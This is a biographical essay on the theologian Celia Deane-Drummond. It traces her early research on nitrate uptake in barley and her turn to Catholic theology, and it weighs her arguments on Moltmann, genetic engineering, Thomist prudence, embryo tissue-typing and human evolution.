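# Celia Deane-Drummond: from plant scientist to Catholic theologian at Oxford

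## Plant physiology and the move to theology, 1977–1994

Celia Deane-Drummond (born 1956) is a Catholic theologian at the University of Oxford who began as a plant physiologist and holds a doctorate in each subject. She directs the Laudato Si' Research Institute at Campion Hall, the university's Jesuit hall, and in 2026 Oxford gave her the title Professor of Contemporary Catholic Theology.

Systematic theology is the study of what Christians believe about God, creation, Christ and the Spirit, and of how those beliefs fit together. A systematic theologian might ask whether God can suffer and, if so, what else Christians would have to believe. Moral theology is the Catholic name for the study of how people should live in the light of faith, including such questions as whether farmers should plant genetically engineered crops. Deane-Drummond's University of Oxford faculty profile, *Professor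 Celia Deane-Drummond*, lists both fields among her interests. Ecotheology is the study of what Christian belief implies for the natural world and its protection, and it draws on both doctrine and ethics. *Vain philosophy* (Mitchell, 2008), a review of her textbook *Eco-Theology*, quotes the field's aim as uncovering "the theological basis for a proper relationship between God, humanity and the cosmos".

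### Training and laboratory posts

Deane-Drummond read natural sciences at Girton College, Cambridge, specialising in botany, and graduated in 1977. She received her first doctorate, in plant physiology, from the University of Reading in 1980. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she held a joint studentship under David Clarkson of the Agricultural Research Council and C. B. Johnson of Reading, and did much of the work at the council's Letcombe station. Her thesis examined how barley uses nitrate after absorbing it. The enzyme nitrate reductase converts nitrate to nitrite, the first step towards making protein. She measured how the enzyme's activity in the roots changed when she cut off the shoot or kept root and shoot at different temperatures.

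Deane-Drummond then held fellowships at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver (1980–82) and at Cambridge (1982–83), followed by a lectureship in botany at Durham from January 1984 to December 1986. She continued to work on barley in Vancouver, then used *Chara corallina*, a freshwater alga with very large cells, at Cambridge and peas at Durham. Her CV lists 34 scientific publications from these years, including the thesis and two unrefereed laboratory reports. Twelve came from her time in Vancouver, and nearly all of those concern a single problem.

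### How nitrate gets into a root

Most crops get much of their nitrogen from the soil as nitrate, an ion with one nitrogen atom, three oxygen atoms and a single negative charge. The inside of a root cell is electrically negative too, so nitrate does not simply drift in. Proteins in the cell membrane carry it across together with positively charged hydrogen ions, at a cost in energy. Meanwhile some of the nitrate already inside escapes again. Physiologists call the inward flow influx and the outward flow efflux, and what the plant gains is the difference:

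net uptake = influx − efflux

Suppose, for illustration, that a gram of root takes in 10 micromoles of nitrate in an hour and loses 6, for a net gain of 4. If a treatment cuts the gain to 2, influx may have dropped from 10 to 8, or efflux may have risen from 6 to 8. Nitrate would disappear from the water around the roots at the same rate in both cases, so measuring that rate alone can't show which one happened.

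To tell them apart, an experimenter needs a label. Radioactive nitrogen-13 has a half-life of only 9.98 minutes (Kronzucker, Glass and Siddiqi, *Inhibition of Nitrate Uptake by Ammonium in Barley*, 1999), so experiments with it need a cyclotron nearby and must finish within an hour or two. Deane-Drummond and Anthony Glass, a botanist at British Columbia, therefore tried chlorate as a substitute for nitrate. Chlorate has the same charge and the same number of oxygen atoms as nitrate, but contains chlorine instead of nitrogen, and chlorine-36 stays radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1981 Deane-Drummond published a quick method of making the labelled chlorate from labelled chloride by electrolysis. A later grant proposal on Grantome, a database of research funding, recommended the same tracer for field studies because a long-lived radioactive form works at low concentrations.

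Chlorate is a useful substitute for nitrate in uptake experiments only if roots take up both in the same way. Deane-Drummond and Glass (1982), in *Nitrate Uptake into Barley (Hordeum vulgare) Plants*, tested this in two ways. They left seedlings for two to six hours in solutions with different proportions of nitrate and chlorate, and found that total uptake was the same whatever the mixture. Then they measured the influx of labelled chlorate over ten minutes with varying amounts of nitrate present. Nitrate slowed chlorate influx in the pattern expected when two substances compete for one carrier, and the root cells did not appear to discriminate between them.

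The same study estimated how quickly the contents of a root cell turn over. The two researchers loaded seedlings with labelled chlorate for six hours, moved them to an unlabelled solution and timed the label as it came back out. The half-time for exchange was 17 minutes for the cytoplasm, the working fluid of the cell, and 20 hours for the vacuole, its large storage sac. Kronzucker and colleagues later used nitrogen-13 to measure cytoplasmic half-lives of roughly 8 to 13 minutes in a different barley variety, so the 17-minute estimate was at least of the right order.

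Deane-Drummond and Glass then used the tracer to study how plants adjust their nitrate uptake. For *Short Term Studies of Nitrate Uptake into Barley Plants Using Ion-Specific Electrodes* (1983), they grew barley in solutions held at either 10 or 200 micromolar nitrate, then gave all the plants 200 micromolar and measured net uptake continuously with computer-controlled electrodes. The plants grown at 10 micromolar at first absorbed nitrate several times faster than the others, but slowed to a new steady rate within ten minutes. Influx, measured with labelled chlorate, looked the same regardless of the plants' earlier nitrate supply. The difference was in efflux, which rose with the amount of nitrate already in the root.

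On that reading, barley controls its nitrate supply mainly by changing how much nitrate it lets out. At Cambridge and Durham she developed the idea into what she called a substrate cycling model, in which nitrate constantly moves in and out, and applied it to *Chara* and peas. Such a cycle would make the plant responsive, although it looks wasteful. For illustration, if 10 units of nitrate enter and efflux falls by a third, from 6 to 4, the plant's net gain rises by half, from 4 to 6.

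### What later experiments did to the results

Ammonium, the other main form of nitrogen that roots absorb, posed a problem for the model. It cuts nitrate uptake within minutes, and physiologists disagreed about how. In a companion paper, part II of *Short Term Studies of Nitrate Uptake into Barley Plants*, Deane-Drummond and Glass (1983) reported that ammonium had no effect on influx. They held that it stimulates efflux, which was consistent with the rest of their account.

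Nitrogen-13 experiments soon produced contrary evidence. Glass himself published one in 1985, and Clarkson, her former supervisor, co-authored another in 1986. In both, ammonium inhibited influx, and other groups reported the same. Glass and his co-workers also came to doubt the chlorate method he had helped introduce, and suggested that disturbance of the plants during experiments had caused some of the large effluxes in earlier work.

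The argument continued into the 1990s, partly because laboratories used different species and tracers, and partly because nobody had measured both flows directly and at the same time. Kronzucker and colleagues, again including Glass, did so in 1999. In barley supplied with 0.1 millimolar nitrate, adding ammonium lowered influx from 8.61 to 5.77 micromoles per gram of root per hour and raised efflux from 0.57 to 0.84, so influx changed about ten times as much as efflux. At 10 millimolar nitrate, ammonium made no significant difference to either. Efflux rose as soon as ammonium was added, but the rise faded when the ammonium was withdrawn and seemed not to last under steady conditions. It mattered most in plants that had received no nitrate beforehand, whose influx was very small to start with.

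Deane-Drummond and Glass had seen a real effect but greatly overestimated how much it explained. Later work contradicted their claim that ammonium does not affect influx. The first 1983 study also needed amending, because influx does depend on the plant's earlier nitrate supply. In *Studies of the regulation of nitrate influx by barley seedlings*, Siddiqi, Glass, Ruth and colleagues (1989) found that a first exposure to nitrate activates the uptake system and increases influx, which then falls as nitrate builds up in the root. They could not determine whether nitrate itself or a product made from it causes the fall.

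By then she had left the field. Her last plant papers came out in 1987.

### Why she left

In 2020 she explained the change in an interview with Charles Camosy for the Catholic news site Crux. She said that a laboratory next door to hers was rapidly developing genetically modified crops, and she began to worry about the ethics and the effects on farming around the world. Her scientific colleagues were not really discussing these issues and largely dismissed her concerns when she raised them, and she went to train in theology. She did not name the laboratory or the year. Since researchers first produced genetically engineered plants in the early 1980s, Cambridge and Durham are the most likely settings.

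Deane-Drummond was seriously interested in theology before she gave up the laboratory. According to her CV, she received a postgraduate diploma in Christian studies in 1983 from Regent College, an evangelical graduate school in Vancouver. She was still a working scientist then, with three years at Durham ahead of her. Engineered crops are therefore too simple an explanation for her move to theology, but they seem to have presented a problem for which she needed both kinds of training. She returned to it at length in her later writing on genetic engineering.

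She told Camosy that a week in Assisi was a very significant part of her journey to becoming a Roman Catholic. She stayed in a community that existed to teach Franciscan life by having people live it. They slept on rough straw bales, ate together and reflected on the writings of Francis of Assisi, the thirteenth-century friar whom Catholics associate with love of animals and the natural world. She said the week made an interest in the non-human world inevitable, though her years in the laboratory, trying to work out how things other than humans function, had already been a source of that interest. She gave no date for the week or for her becoming a Catholic, but said she became a Catholic before she became a Catholic moral theologian.

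Her formal study of theology began in earnest after Durham, but sources disagree about where she took her first degree in the subject. The University of Oxford and Metanexus, in its profile *Celia Deane-Drummond*, list both that degree and her doctorate in theology as from Manchester. Her own CV lists the first degree as from Trinity College, Bristol, an Anglican theological college, in 1989, and the doctorate as from Manchester. The Laudato Si' Research Institute's *Celia Deane-Drummond* and the Berkley Center's profile of her also place the first degree in Bristol, and there is little reason to doubt this.

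### Moltmann's doctrine of creation

Her second doctorate was on the German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann (1926–2024). Richard Bauckham supervised the thesis, *Towards a green theology through analysis of the ecological motif* (1992). She also wrote a book on the subject, *Ecology in Jürgen Moltmann's Theology*, and a second edition appeared in 2016. Moltmann was already known for *Theology of Hope*, on the promise of Christ's resurrection, and *The Crucified God*, on God's share in human suffering. He addressed the environmental crisis in *God in Creation*.

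*A Critique of Jürgen Moltmann's Green Theology* (Deane-Drummond, 1992), published in the year of the thesis, sets out Moltmann's position and her disagreement with it. Moltmann thought that Christians had for too long pictured God as a monarch who rules over subjects and demands obedience, and that people who believe in such a God tend to treat nature the same way. He therefore reworked the doctrine of God, emphasising relationship where earlier theologians had emphasised sovereignty. In his account, God is Father, Son and Spirit, each dwelling in the others, an idea that Eastern Orthodox theologians call perichoresis. He believed that human communities, and their dealings with the rest of nature, should have the same character.

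Moltmann then asked how a world distinct from God could come to exist. He borrowed from the Jewish mystic Isaac Luria the notion of *zimzum*, the idea that God withdrew into himself before creation to make room for the world. Moltmann read this withdrawal as an act of humility, consistent with Christ's self-emptying on the cross. In his view, God remains present in the world through the Spirit, down to the structure of matter. This is panentheism, the view that the world exists in God, as distinct from pantheism, which identifies the two. He also held that Christ redeems the whole cosmos, not only human beings.

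Moltmann pictured the end of this history as the sabbath, when God comes to rest in creation and enjoys it, and all creatures share his life without becoming God. Until then, he thought, people should regard nature as a companion. He kept the older idea that humans are its stewards, but as only one part of the relationship.

She thought Moltmann's attack on the idea of God as a tyrant was an important corrective, and she welcomed his picture of humans as creatures related to other creatures. But her nine numbered comments are mostly critical, and the first draws on her background in biology. Ecologists use words such as niche and interdependence for particular relations between organisms and their surroundings. Moltmann extended these words to the inner life of God, and she judged the result to be "not so much dialogue, as a borrowing of language". She had a similar complaint about his fondness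 for the Gaia hypothesis, the proposal that living things and their surroundings form one self-regulating system. He took from it the idea that everything is connected but failed to distance himself from the philosophy that came with it, which did not fit his own belief in a history centred on Christ.

She also criticised Moltmann on doctrine. She objected that an "inner shrinkage" in God makes sense only if God takes up space, and that the idea is absent from church teaching. She doubted that the idea was still Luria's after Moltmann had adapted it. He seemed to her to use it to read the crucifixion back into God's eternal being, so that readers could no longer distinguish what God is from what God does in history. She also found it hard to connect his cosmic Christ, who suffers in and through all creation, with the human Jesus.

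Her moral objection was to Moltmann's later claim that the sufferings of creation are necessary, the birth-pangs of a new world. If ecological damage is necessary, she argued, people have a reason to put up with it instead of attacking its causes, whereas his *Theology of Hope* had urged the opposite. Moltmann had a partial answer, since he also taught that sharing in the world's suffering makes believers more alert to evil and readier to work against it. But that explains why Christians should act, not why the suffering had to happen, so her objection to the word "necessary" stands.

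She ended with the consequences for science. If people came to treat nature as kin and friend, and believed that Christ suffers in it, Western research, with its pressure for efficiency, results and the management of resources, could hardly continue as it was. She asked whether a Christian must then give up science as we know it or give up this account of Christ. Moltmann hoped that Christ would somehow redeem evolution, and presumably human research along with it. She was not convinced, and thought the issue "just too complex to be resolved through cosmic Christology". A year later, in *Biology and Theology in Conversation*, she took up the more basic question of whether theology and natural science can hold a dialogue at all. She described one camp that put theology's questions wholly outside science and another that treated theology as one more science. She also remarked on theologians'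 recent habit of casting early scientists as villains.

While she was writing all this, she earned her living from part-time jobs. From 1991 to 1993 she was a visiting lecturer at Manchester, where her subjects included biology and theology, Celtic spirituality and caring for the earth. From 1991 to 1994 she also worked for the International Consultancy on Religion, Education and Culture, which produced some of the first teaching materials on religion and ecology and later gave rise to the Alliance of Religions and Conservation. In December 1992 she spoke for it to Manchester's student union alongside a Muslim and a Hindu colleague. She surveyed British theological colleges on how much they taught about the environment, and in June 1994 she spoke at an Orthodox summer school on the island of Halki, near Istanbul, about bringing ecology into the training of clergy. That year she also qualified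 as a secondary-school teacher of religious education, with science as her second subject. In September she became a lecturer in theology at University College Chester.

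## Genetic engineering, wisdom and the centre at Chester, 1994–2011

Deane-Drummond worked for seventeen years at University College Chester, a church foundation whose students took degrees from the University of Liverpool. She became a senior lecturer in 1996 but, according to her CV, had no permanent contract until December 1998. She became a reader in September 1999 and was given a chair in theology and the biosciences in August 2000. Her teaching ranged from Celtic Christianity and Black theology to medical ethics, and until 2002 she also ran a master's degree in adult education. In 1996 a college prize of £1,000 paid for three months away from teaching, when she completed *Theology and Biotechnology* (1997), her first book on genetic engineering.

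### A centre on small grants

The college's academic board approved a Centre for Religion and the Biosciences in March 2000, with Deane-Drummond as founder and director. Arthur Peacocke, a biochemist and Anglican priest who had won the Templeton Prize the year before, opened it on 28 February 2002 in front of more than a hundred people.

The centre ran on very little money. The Christendom Trust gave £5,000 a year for three years, and the Metanexus Institute, an American body that promotes dialogue between science and religion, added $5,000 a year from 2003 to 2006. Metanexus Institute's *Centre for Religion and the Biosciences* reports that this paid for public lectures meant partly for school pupils and local clergy, quarterly study groups, and an annual conference. A master's degree in science and religion took its first students in 2003/04 and let them combine theology with modules from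 biology, geography, and health and social science. In 2009/10 the degree became one stream of a general MA in theology.

The centre's most durable work was its edited books. Three came from colloquia supported by St Deiniol's Library, a residential library at Hawarden, just over the Welsh border. A colloquium on genetics in March 2002 led to *Brave New World?* (2003), and one on medical ethics in June 2005 led to *Future Perfect?* (2006), which Deane-Drummond edited with the theologian Peter Scott. The third, on animals, took place in November 2007 and led to *Creaturely Theology* (2009), which she edited with David Clough, a colleague at Chester. In her own chapter she asked whether animals are moral, a question she pursued much further after she left.

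The M B Reckitt Trust's *Centre for Religion and the Biosciences, University of Chester* credits the centre with helping the college become a university in 2005. It describes what a grant achieved, so it is likely to be generous. Still, the centre gave a small department a national profile. While directing it, Deane-Drummond also edited the journal *Ecotheology* from March 2001 to 2006, increasing it to four issues a year, and chaired the Science and Religion Forum, a British society, from 2003 to 2006.

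The library made her an honorary fellow in 2003, and the Royal Society of Arts elected her a fellow in 2004. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, gave her an essay prize in 1997 and picked two of her books for its list of outstanding titles in 2004 and 2005. She sat on the foundation's advisory board at the time, so its recognition is a less independent measure of her standing than the top grade that Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council later gave her application for research leave.

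### What is wrong with a modified crop?

In the essay that won the 1997 prize, *Genetic engineering for the environment*, Deane-Drummond (1995) returned to a worry about modified crops from her years as a scientist. She began by noting that researchers had spent more on strawberries that could survive frost, for the spring market in the United States, than on improving cassava, beans or maize for poorer countries. The American patent office had given one company, Agracetus, rights over all genetically engineered cotton. In Britain, a government committee had not consulted the public before letting a Belgian firm release rapeseed that could withstand the herbicide Basta. Rapeseed can cross with wild mustard, so the resistance might spread to weeds. Companies and researchers had by then made more than sixty small releases of modified organisms in Britain, but only one scientific study had looked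 at the environmental consequences.

She did not think genetic engineering wrong in itself. As a biologist, she rejected some critics' claim that it invades a species' biological integrity, arguing that species have no such integrity because they evolve and share much of their machinery with one another. She proposed instead that engineers should respect the interests of the creature they alter. By that test, it would be wrong to engineer farm animals to be passive so that they tolerate overcrowding.

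Herbicide-resistant rapeseed passes a test based on the creature's own interests, because a plant that survives spraying is, if anything, better off. Deane-Drummond saw this and concluded that the test was too narrow, because the likely harm was to the surrounding ecosystem and to the farmers who would depend on one company for both seed and herbicide. She needed a standard that also covered them.

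### Public unease

In early 1999 a row over genetically modified food broke out in Britain. Politicians, newspapers and scientific institutions tried to separate rational concerns, by which they meant scientifically supported ones, from hysteria. Deane-Drummond had been working since 1997 with researchers at Lancaster University who studied public attitudes to the environment. In *Genetically modified theology*, Deane-Drummond, Grove-White and Szerszynski (2001) argued that these commentators had misunderstood what the public was objecting to.

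Their evidence came from focus groups that the Lancaster researchers had held with people of various classes and ages in late 1996 and early 1997, well before the row. According to the article's introduction, which the M B Reckitt Trust reprints, people wanted to know where the technology was leading, what nobody had yet thought to look for, and whom they could trust after BSE, the cattle disease that had infected people through beef. Official committees assessed the safety of one product at a time, so they could not answer questions about where the whole enterprise was heading.

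The three authors held that the public's reactions were reasonable and fundamentally theological. In their view, people worried less about being poisoned than about the motives of companies and governments, how seriously these institutions took what they were doing, and what they assumed about the place of human beings in the world.

The Lancaster team had concluded in 1997 that the regulatory system had little public legitimacy, and the events of 1999 supported that conclusion. The theological claim is harder to establish. It rests on an inference from what participants seemed to take for granted about nature, and a sociologist could explain the same remarks as distrust of institutions. Focus groups also show what kinds of worry exist, but not how common they are. But the article did identify the character and motives of the people in charge as something safety assessments left out. Deane-Drummond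 was already moving towards virtue ethics, which starts from character.

### Wisdom and Sophia

The standard Deane-Drummond was looking for was wisdom. In her inaugural lecture as a professor, she argued that the possible control of human evolution through genetics required a search for wisdom as well as science. *Creation Through Wisdom* (2000) set out the theology behind this argument, and *Wisdom with justice* (2002) restated it for a journal on science and environmental politics.

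The book of Proverbs portrays Wisdom as a woman who works beside God at the creation. The seventeenth-century naturalist John Ray took this to mean that plants and animals bear traces of God's mind. Sergius Bulgakov (1871–1944), a Russian Orthodox priest who taught in Paris, went much further, holding that Sophia, the Greek for wisdom, belongs to God's own being, and that the same wisdom exists in created form in the world, where it is still unfolding. Other Orthodox theologians, including Vladimir Lossky, attacked the doctrine. A common objection was that it seemed to add a fourth person to the Trinity.

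Deane-Drummond took from Bulgakov the idea that wisdom is essential to God. She identified this wisdom, Sophia, with Christ, the Word (Logos) of John's Gospel, to avoid the charge of adding a fourth person to the Trinity. She described creation as "in love, but through wisdom". If every creature embodies some of God's wisdom, people owe it respect whether or not it is useful to them. She also insisted on including what the apostle Paul calls the wisdom of the cross, so that her theology would address nature's cruelty as well as its beauty and order.

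Some of this is hard to reconcile with her earlier work. She wrote that God discovers wisdom in the created world, and that the loss of a species could be called a loss in God. In 1992 she had criticised Moltmann for making it impossible to distinguish what God is from what God does in history. Her own account of a God who discovers and loses things as the world goes on is open to the same objection, which *Wisdom with justice* does not answer.

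### Prudence

A regulator who believes that wisdom runs through creation still has to decide whether to approve a crop. For such decisions, Deane-Drummond turned to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas and his account of prudence, or practical wisdom, the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. Aquinas divides the work of prudence into taking counsel, judging and acting. Five of the abilities he says it draws on concern knowing: memory, reason, understanding, ingenuity and a readiness to learn from others. The other three concern doing: foresight, circumspection (attention to the circumstances) and caution.

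In *Wisdom with justice* she applied several of these to modified crops. Using foresight, she doubted rice engineered to supply vitamin A, since hunger usually has economic and social causes that a new grain does not address. That is a reason to limit expectations of the rice, but hardly a reason not to grow it. Circumspection meant admitting how little ecologists knew about releasing modified organisms. She also applied caution to claims of harm. She regarded exaggerating a risk as a failure of prudence too, and criticised campaigners who had inflated Arpad Pusztai's experiments with modified potatoes into a claim that genetic modification gives rats serious intestinal infections.

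Aquinas also describes counterfeits of prudence. "Sham prudence" is skill in pursuing a bad end. Deane-Drummond's example was a seed company that makes its seed sterile so that farmers must buy more each year. The method is effective, but its end ignores the farmers' needs. "Incomplete prudence" pursues a real good, but only for a few. With these ideas she could explain what was wrong with the herbicide-resistant rapeseed, which she could not do with her earlier test.

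They also gave her an answer to the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators should hold back when they don't understand a risk. She thought the principle was a secular remnant of prudence. It keeps the caution but drops the other seven abilities, so a committee can use it to justify waiting but not to decide what to do.

She held that prudence must be accompanied by justice, and her example was a dispute in India. Ten thousand hectares of insect-resistant cotton had been discovered in Gujarat, grown from seed that a small firm, Navbharat, had sold without paying Monsanto, the American company behind the technology. She accepted that Navbharat might have broken patent law, but called it dishonourable for Monsanto to demand payment from a country that could hardly afford it. She also admitted that nobody was sure Monsanto held an Indian patent. If it didn't, there is little basis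 for either the legal case against Navbharat or her complaint that the Indian authorities may have been imprudent to grant the patent.

Writing in the same journal, Donald Bruce (2002) disputed Deane-Drummond's argument that deciding case by case obscures the wider purposes of a technology. He defended the approach by citing *Engineering Genesis*, a study he had worked on that examined particular modified crops and animals one after another. *Engineering Genesis* considered both the consequences of an alteration and whether it was wrong in itself, and identified the values behind each party's position. His example weakens her claim that attention to cases narrows the view, since it shows that a case study can also examine motives.

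*The Ethics of Nature* (2004) extended the approach to cloning and stem cells, and *Genetics and Christian Ethics* (2006) applied it to human genetics, from screening and counselling to gene therapy and patents. By then Deane-Drummond was drawing less on Sophia and more on Aquinas. In her postscript to the 2006 book, she names the four cardinal virtues of prudence, justice, fortitude and temperance, together with faith, hope and charity, and treats wisdom as both learned and received from the Holy Spirit.

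### Choosing an embryo to save a sibling

From February 2004 to 2007 she was a co-opted member of the ethics and law committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment in Britain. In *Fabricated Humans?*, Deane-Drummond (2005) examined the authority's hardest recent cases.

The Hashmi and Whitaker families each had a child with a serious blood disorder and wanted another child with matching tissue, so that doctors could use stem cells from the baby's umbilical cord. Clinics can look for a match by creating embryos through IVF, removing one cell from each at the eight-cell stage and testing it. The Hashmis' son had beta thalassaemia, an inherited disease, and the HFEA allowed them to test embryos for the disease and for a tissue match at the same time. The Whitakers' son had an anaemia that had arisen spontaneously, so there was no inherited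 disease to look for, and the HFEA refused them a test for tissue match alone. It reasoned that a biopsy should benefit the embryo that undergoes it. The Whitakers went to Chicago for the IVF and the tissue test, and later had a matching child.

Deane-Drummond started from the premise that all human life has value but that a foetus deserves more protection as it develops, so she considered embryo testing open to moral debate. This departed from the teaching of her own church, which rejects IVF.

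Her discussion of the Whitaker case covers all three of Aquinas's acts, though not in order. To take counsel, those deciding must find out whether the family has tried every other treatment and what risks the biopsy carries. They should also remember how earlier generations abused people they considered unfit, and listen to people who live with genetic disorders. On judgement, she weighed the fear that the new child would be merely a means to an end. She argued that nobody can be certain of the parents' motives, but that they would most likely love this child like any other. She added that a sibling who was not a match and had to watch the sick child die might suffer at least as much psychological harm as one chosen as a donor.

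Deane-Drummond accepted the procedure, provided that it was used only as a last resort, that the children's psychological welfare was monitored, and that the question was reopened if biopsy was found to cause disease.

She also thought the HFEA had been inconsistent, because a couple who need an embryo that is both healthy and a match will discard more embryos than a couple who need only a match. This argument is weaker than she supposed. When both parents carry a recessive disease such as beta thalassaemia, three in four embryos are free of it and a quarter of those match, so three in sixteen are usable. For the Whitakers, who needed only a match, the figure was four in sixteen. The Hashmis would need more embryos, but in both cases the clinic would reject, on average, three healthy embryos for every one it could use. Her main point still holds, because the HFEA was allowing the Hashmis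 to discard healthy embryos that did not match while forbidding the Whitakers to do the same. The authority later changed its policy and allowed tissue typing alone.

Her approval was limited. Screening for Down's syndrome troubled her because it presented termination as a kind of treatment, and she wanted parents to hear about the good lives that disabled people can lead. When Ian Wilmut, the cloner of Dolly the sheep, proposed correcting inherited disease through cloned and modified embryos, she dismissed the idea as "entirely unwarranted". She also rejected the argument that, because the world is already unequal, the rich may as well buy genetic advantages for their children.

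The reviewer of *Genetics and Christian Ethics* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praised Deane-Drummond's grasp of the science and highly recommended the book, but doubted that her theory produced her conclusions. The reviewer thought a virtue ethicist could hold those conclusions, but that they did not clearly follow from the idea of prudence. People who understood the facts equally well might disagree about what was prudent. The reviewer expected Mennonite and Presbyterian friends to differ, and saw no neutral way to decide between them.

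The Whitaker case supports the reviewer. The argument for allowing tissue typing depends on the premise that an early embryo has less claim to protection than a later one, and Deane-Drummond assumed this before she applied prudence. A Catholic who thought the embryo a person from conception could deliberate just as carefully and refuse. But the reviewer also found a strength in her approach that rival theories lack. Limits on technology only work if the people who set and obey them have the character to do so, such as company directors temperate enough to forgo some profit or legislators with the fortitude to pass an unpopular law. Few writers on genetics had asked what such people would need to be like.

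### *Christ and Evolution*

Deane-Drummond wrote *Christ and Evolution: Wonder and Wisdom* (2009) on eight months' leave funded by the research council. In it she returned from ethics to doctrine. Christians believe that God became human in one man at one moment, while biologists describe humans as a late branch of a very long history. Some theologians keep the two accounts apart. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin fused them, with Christ as the point towards which evolution is heading. Deane-Drummond wanted to avoid both approaches.

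Her alternative came from the Swiss Catholic theologian Hans Urs von Balthasar (1905–1988), who described history as a theodrama, in which God and creatures both act. He distinguished drama, whose characters act without knowing how it will end, from epic, which looks back on events from outside once the outcome is settled. Deane-Drummond thought that people too often tell evolution as an epic of progress in which individual creatures hardly matter. In a drama, accidents and particular lives matter. She also extended Balthasar's drama to include other creatures as participants, rather than as the setting for a story about God and human beings. Christ enters the drama as the Wisdom of God in a living body, which connects the book to her earlier work on Sophia. His death and resurrection concern the whole of creation.

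Treating evolution as a drama handles one of her old difficulties better than Moltmann did. She had objected when he called creation's sufferings necessary, and a drama whose outcome is open to its actors does not require each extinction. The idea is weaker when applied to nonhuman creatures, because actors respond to one another and it is hard to say what a barley plant or a bacterium does in response to God. She had once complained that Moltmann used the language of ecology to describe the inner life of God, and a critic could say that she was using the language of theatre to describe natural selection. The title of a lecture she gave that April, "Degrees of Freedom: Humans as Primates", suggests the reply that freedom comes in degrees and other animals have some of it, though this helps more with apes than with barley.

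She restated the argument in her Boyle Lecture, "Christ and Evolution: A Drama of Wisdom?", in London on 31 January 2012. The chemist Robert Boyle endowed the original lecture series in the seventeenth century, and it has since been revived.

### CAFOD and Copenhagen

Deane-Drummond had advised CAFOD, the Catholic aid agency for England and Wales, on theology since 2004. In July 2009 a grant of £48,000 released her from Chester to work at the agency for a year. According to a profile by Closer to Truth, an American television series on science and philosophy, she joined its spirituality team and worked on environmental justice and climate change. Much of her job was giving talks to parishes and supporters. She also wrote a short book for general readers, *Seeds of Hope: Facing the Challenge of Climate Justice*, which CAFOD published that November.

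She attended the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen from 9 to 14 December 2009 as "theological accompanier" to CAFOD's delegation. The summit closed a few days later without a binding treaty. She addressed this failure in "A Case for Collective Conscience", a paper she gave in Cambridge the following September and published in 2011. Her work on genetics had mostly concerned the judgement of parents, scientists and regulators, but climate change raised the question of whether a whole society can have a conscience. In May 2011 the European Forum for the Study of Religion and the Environment elected her its chair during a conference at Chester on animals as religious subjects. That August she moved to the University of Notre Dame in Indiana.

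## Human evolution and the centre at Notre Dame, 2011–2019

Deane-Drummond joined Notre Dame, a Catholic university, as professor of theology with teaching duties in its College of Science. Her first courses there included a doctoral seminar on science and wisdom and a bioethics course for master's students in global health, according to her CV. She also chaired the European Forum for the Study of Religion and the Environment until 2018. Durham, where she had once lectured in botany, made her an honorary professor in October 2012, and she held the position until 2024.

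### A year at Princeton

Two months after she arrived in Indiana, the Center of Theological Inquiry, a research institute in Princeton, New Jersey, awarded her a senior fellowship worth $150,000. She and Dominic Johnson, a scholar of international relations who had also trained in evolutionary biology, were to lead an inquiry into evolution and human nature from September 2012 to June 2013.

Accounts of the team's size differ. Rosati (2012), in *Evolution and Human Nature*, mentions thirteen scholars at one point but names fourteen people: the two leaders, ten research fellows and two postdoctoral fellows. The University of Notre Dame had also announced twelve scholars besides the leaders. Deane-Drummond's CV gives only eight scholars and two postdoctoral fellows, probably because the John Templeton Foundation paid for eight research fellowships and the Center found the money for two more.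 The foundation's $3.5 million grant covered three such inquiries in successive years. Deane-Drummond had rejoined the foundation's advisory board in 2011.

Theologians and scientists were present in nearly equal numbers. They spent most of their time writing alone and met each week to discuss one another's work in progress. Richard Sosis, an anthropologist at the University of Connecticut, had found that cooperation on Israeli kibbutzim seemed to be greatest among men who prayed together. A woman from a religious settlement then telephoned to ask whether the women there should take up communal prayer to cooperate better. Sosis told her he wouldn't change a community because of one study, and he went to Princeton hoping theologians would help him with such questions. Johnson thought scientists also needed theologians' help with their research, because scientists tended to make large assumptions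 about what religious people believe and do.

In February 2013 seven of the team, including both leaders, published a joint statement, ProSocial World's *Darwin Day* (2013). They agreed that evolution was not in dispute and that religious commitment had helped to shape the human species. They rejected the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that science and religion have entirely separate subjects. They admitted that they had sometimes come close to an impasse, and they expected the year to produce better questions rather than answers. Their agreement is less striking than it sounds, because the Center had chosen people who already wanted this kind of conversation and Deane-Drummond was the only theologian who signed.

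From 2013 to 2023 she co-edited a new journal, *Philosophy, Theology and the Sciences*, for which she had planned a special issue on the inquiry's theme. The inquiry also brought her together for a year with Agustín Fuentes, a Notre Dame anthropologist, with whom she later produced two books.

### Other animals and the image of God

According to Genesis, God made human beings in his image. Theologians have often located that image in something they thought only humans possess, such as reason, language or free will. Biologists keep finding partial versions of these abilities in other species, so a theologian who relies on one of them may eventually have to abandon that argument. Deane-Drummond (2012) observed that official Catholic teaching had gradually come to terms with evolution, perhaps most clearly in a 1996 address by Pope John Paul II. But the pope made an exception for the human soul,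 which he said God creates directly.

In *The Wisdom of the Liminal* (2014), Deane-Drummond questioned the usual ways of distinguishing humans from other animals. The title refers to thresholds, such as the one between humans and their nearest relatives. She argued that people become fully themselves by encountering God, after the pattern of Christ, and through their relationships with one another and with other animals. She still thought humans "remarkably different from" other animals, but held that they had become so in the company of those animals.

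She took Aquinas as her main guide because he had inherited Aristotle's interest in other kinds of creature. Shepherd (2016), reviewing the book for the environmental journal *The Trumpeter*, gives language as an example. Aquinas counted outward gestures as part of language, and Deane-Drummond used this to question whether language separates humans from other species as sharply as people suppose. But his comparisons with animals support her method better than her conclusion, because he held that only creatures with an intellect, meaning humans and angels, bear God's image, and that other creatures show only a trace of their maker.

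Deane-Drummond also drew on the primatologist Frans de Waal to argue that cooperation is basic to life, even in the simplest organisms, and not a veneer over selfishness. She presented this as a correction to Richard Dawkins's theory of the selfish gene, but the two views conflict less than she suggested. Dawkins calls genes selfish because the genes that persist are the ones that get copied, and a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives. And if even the simplest organisms cooperate, cooperation alone is far from enough for morality.

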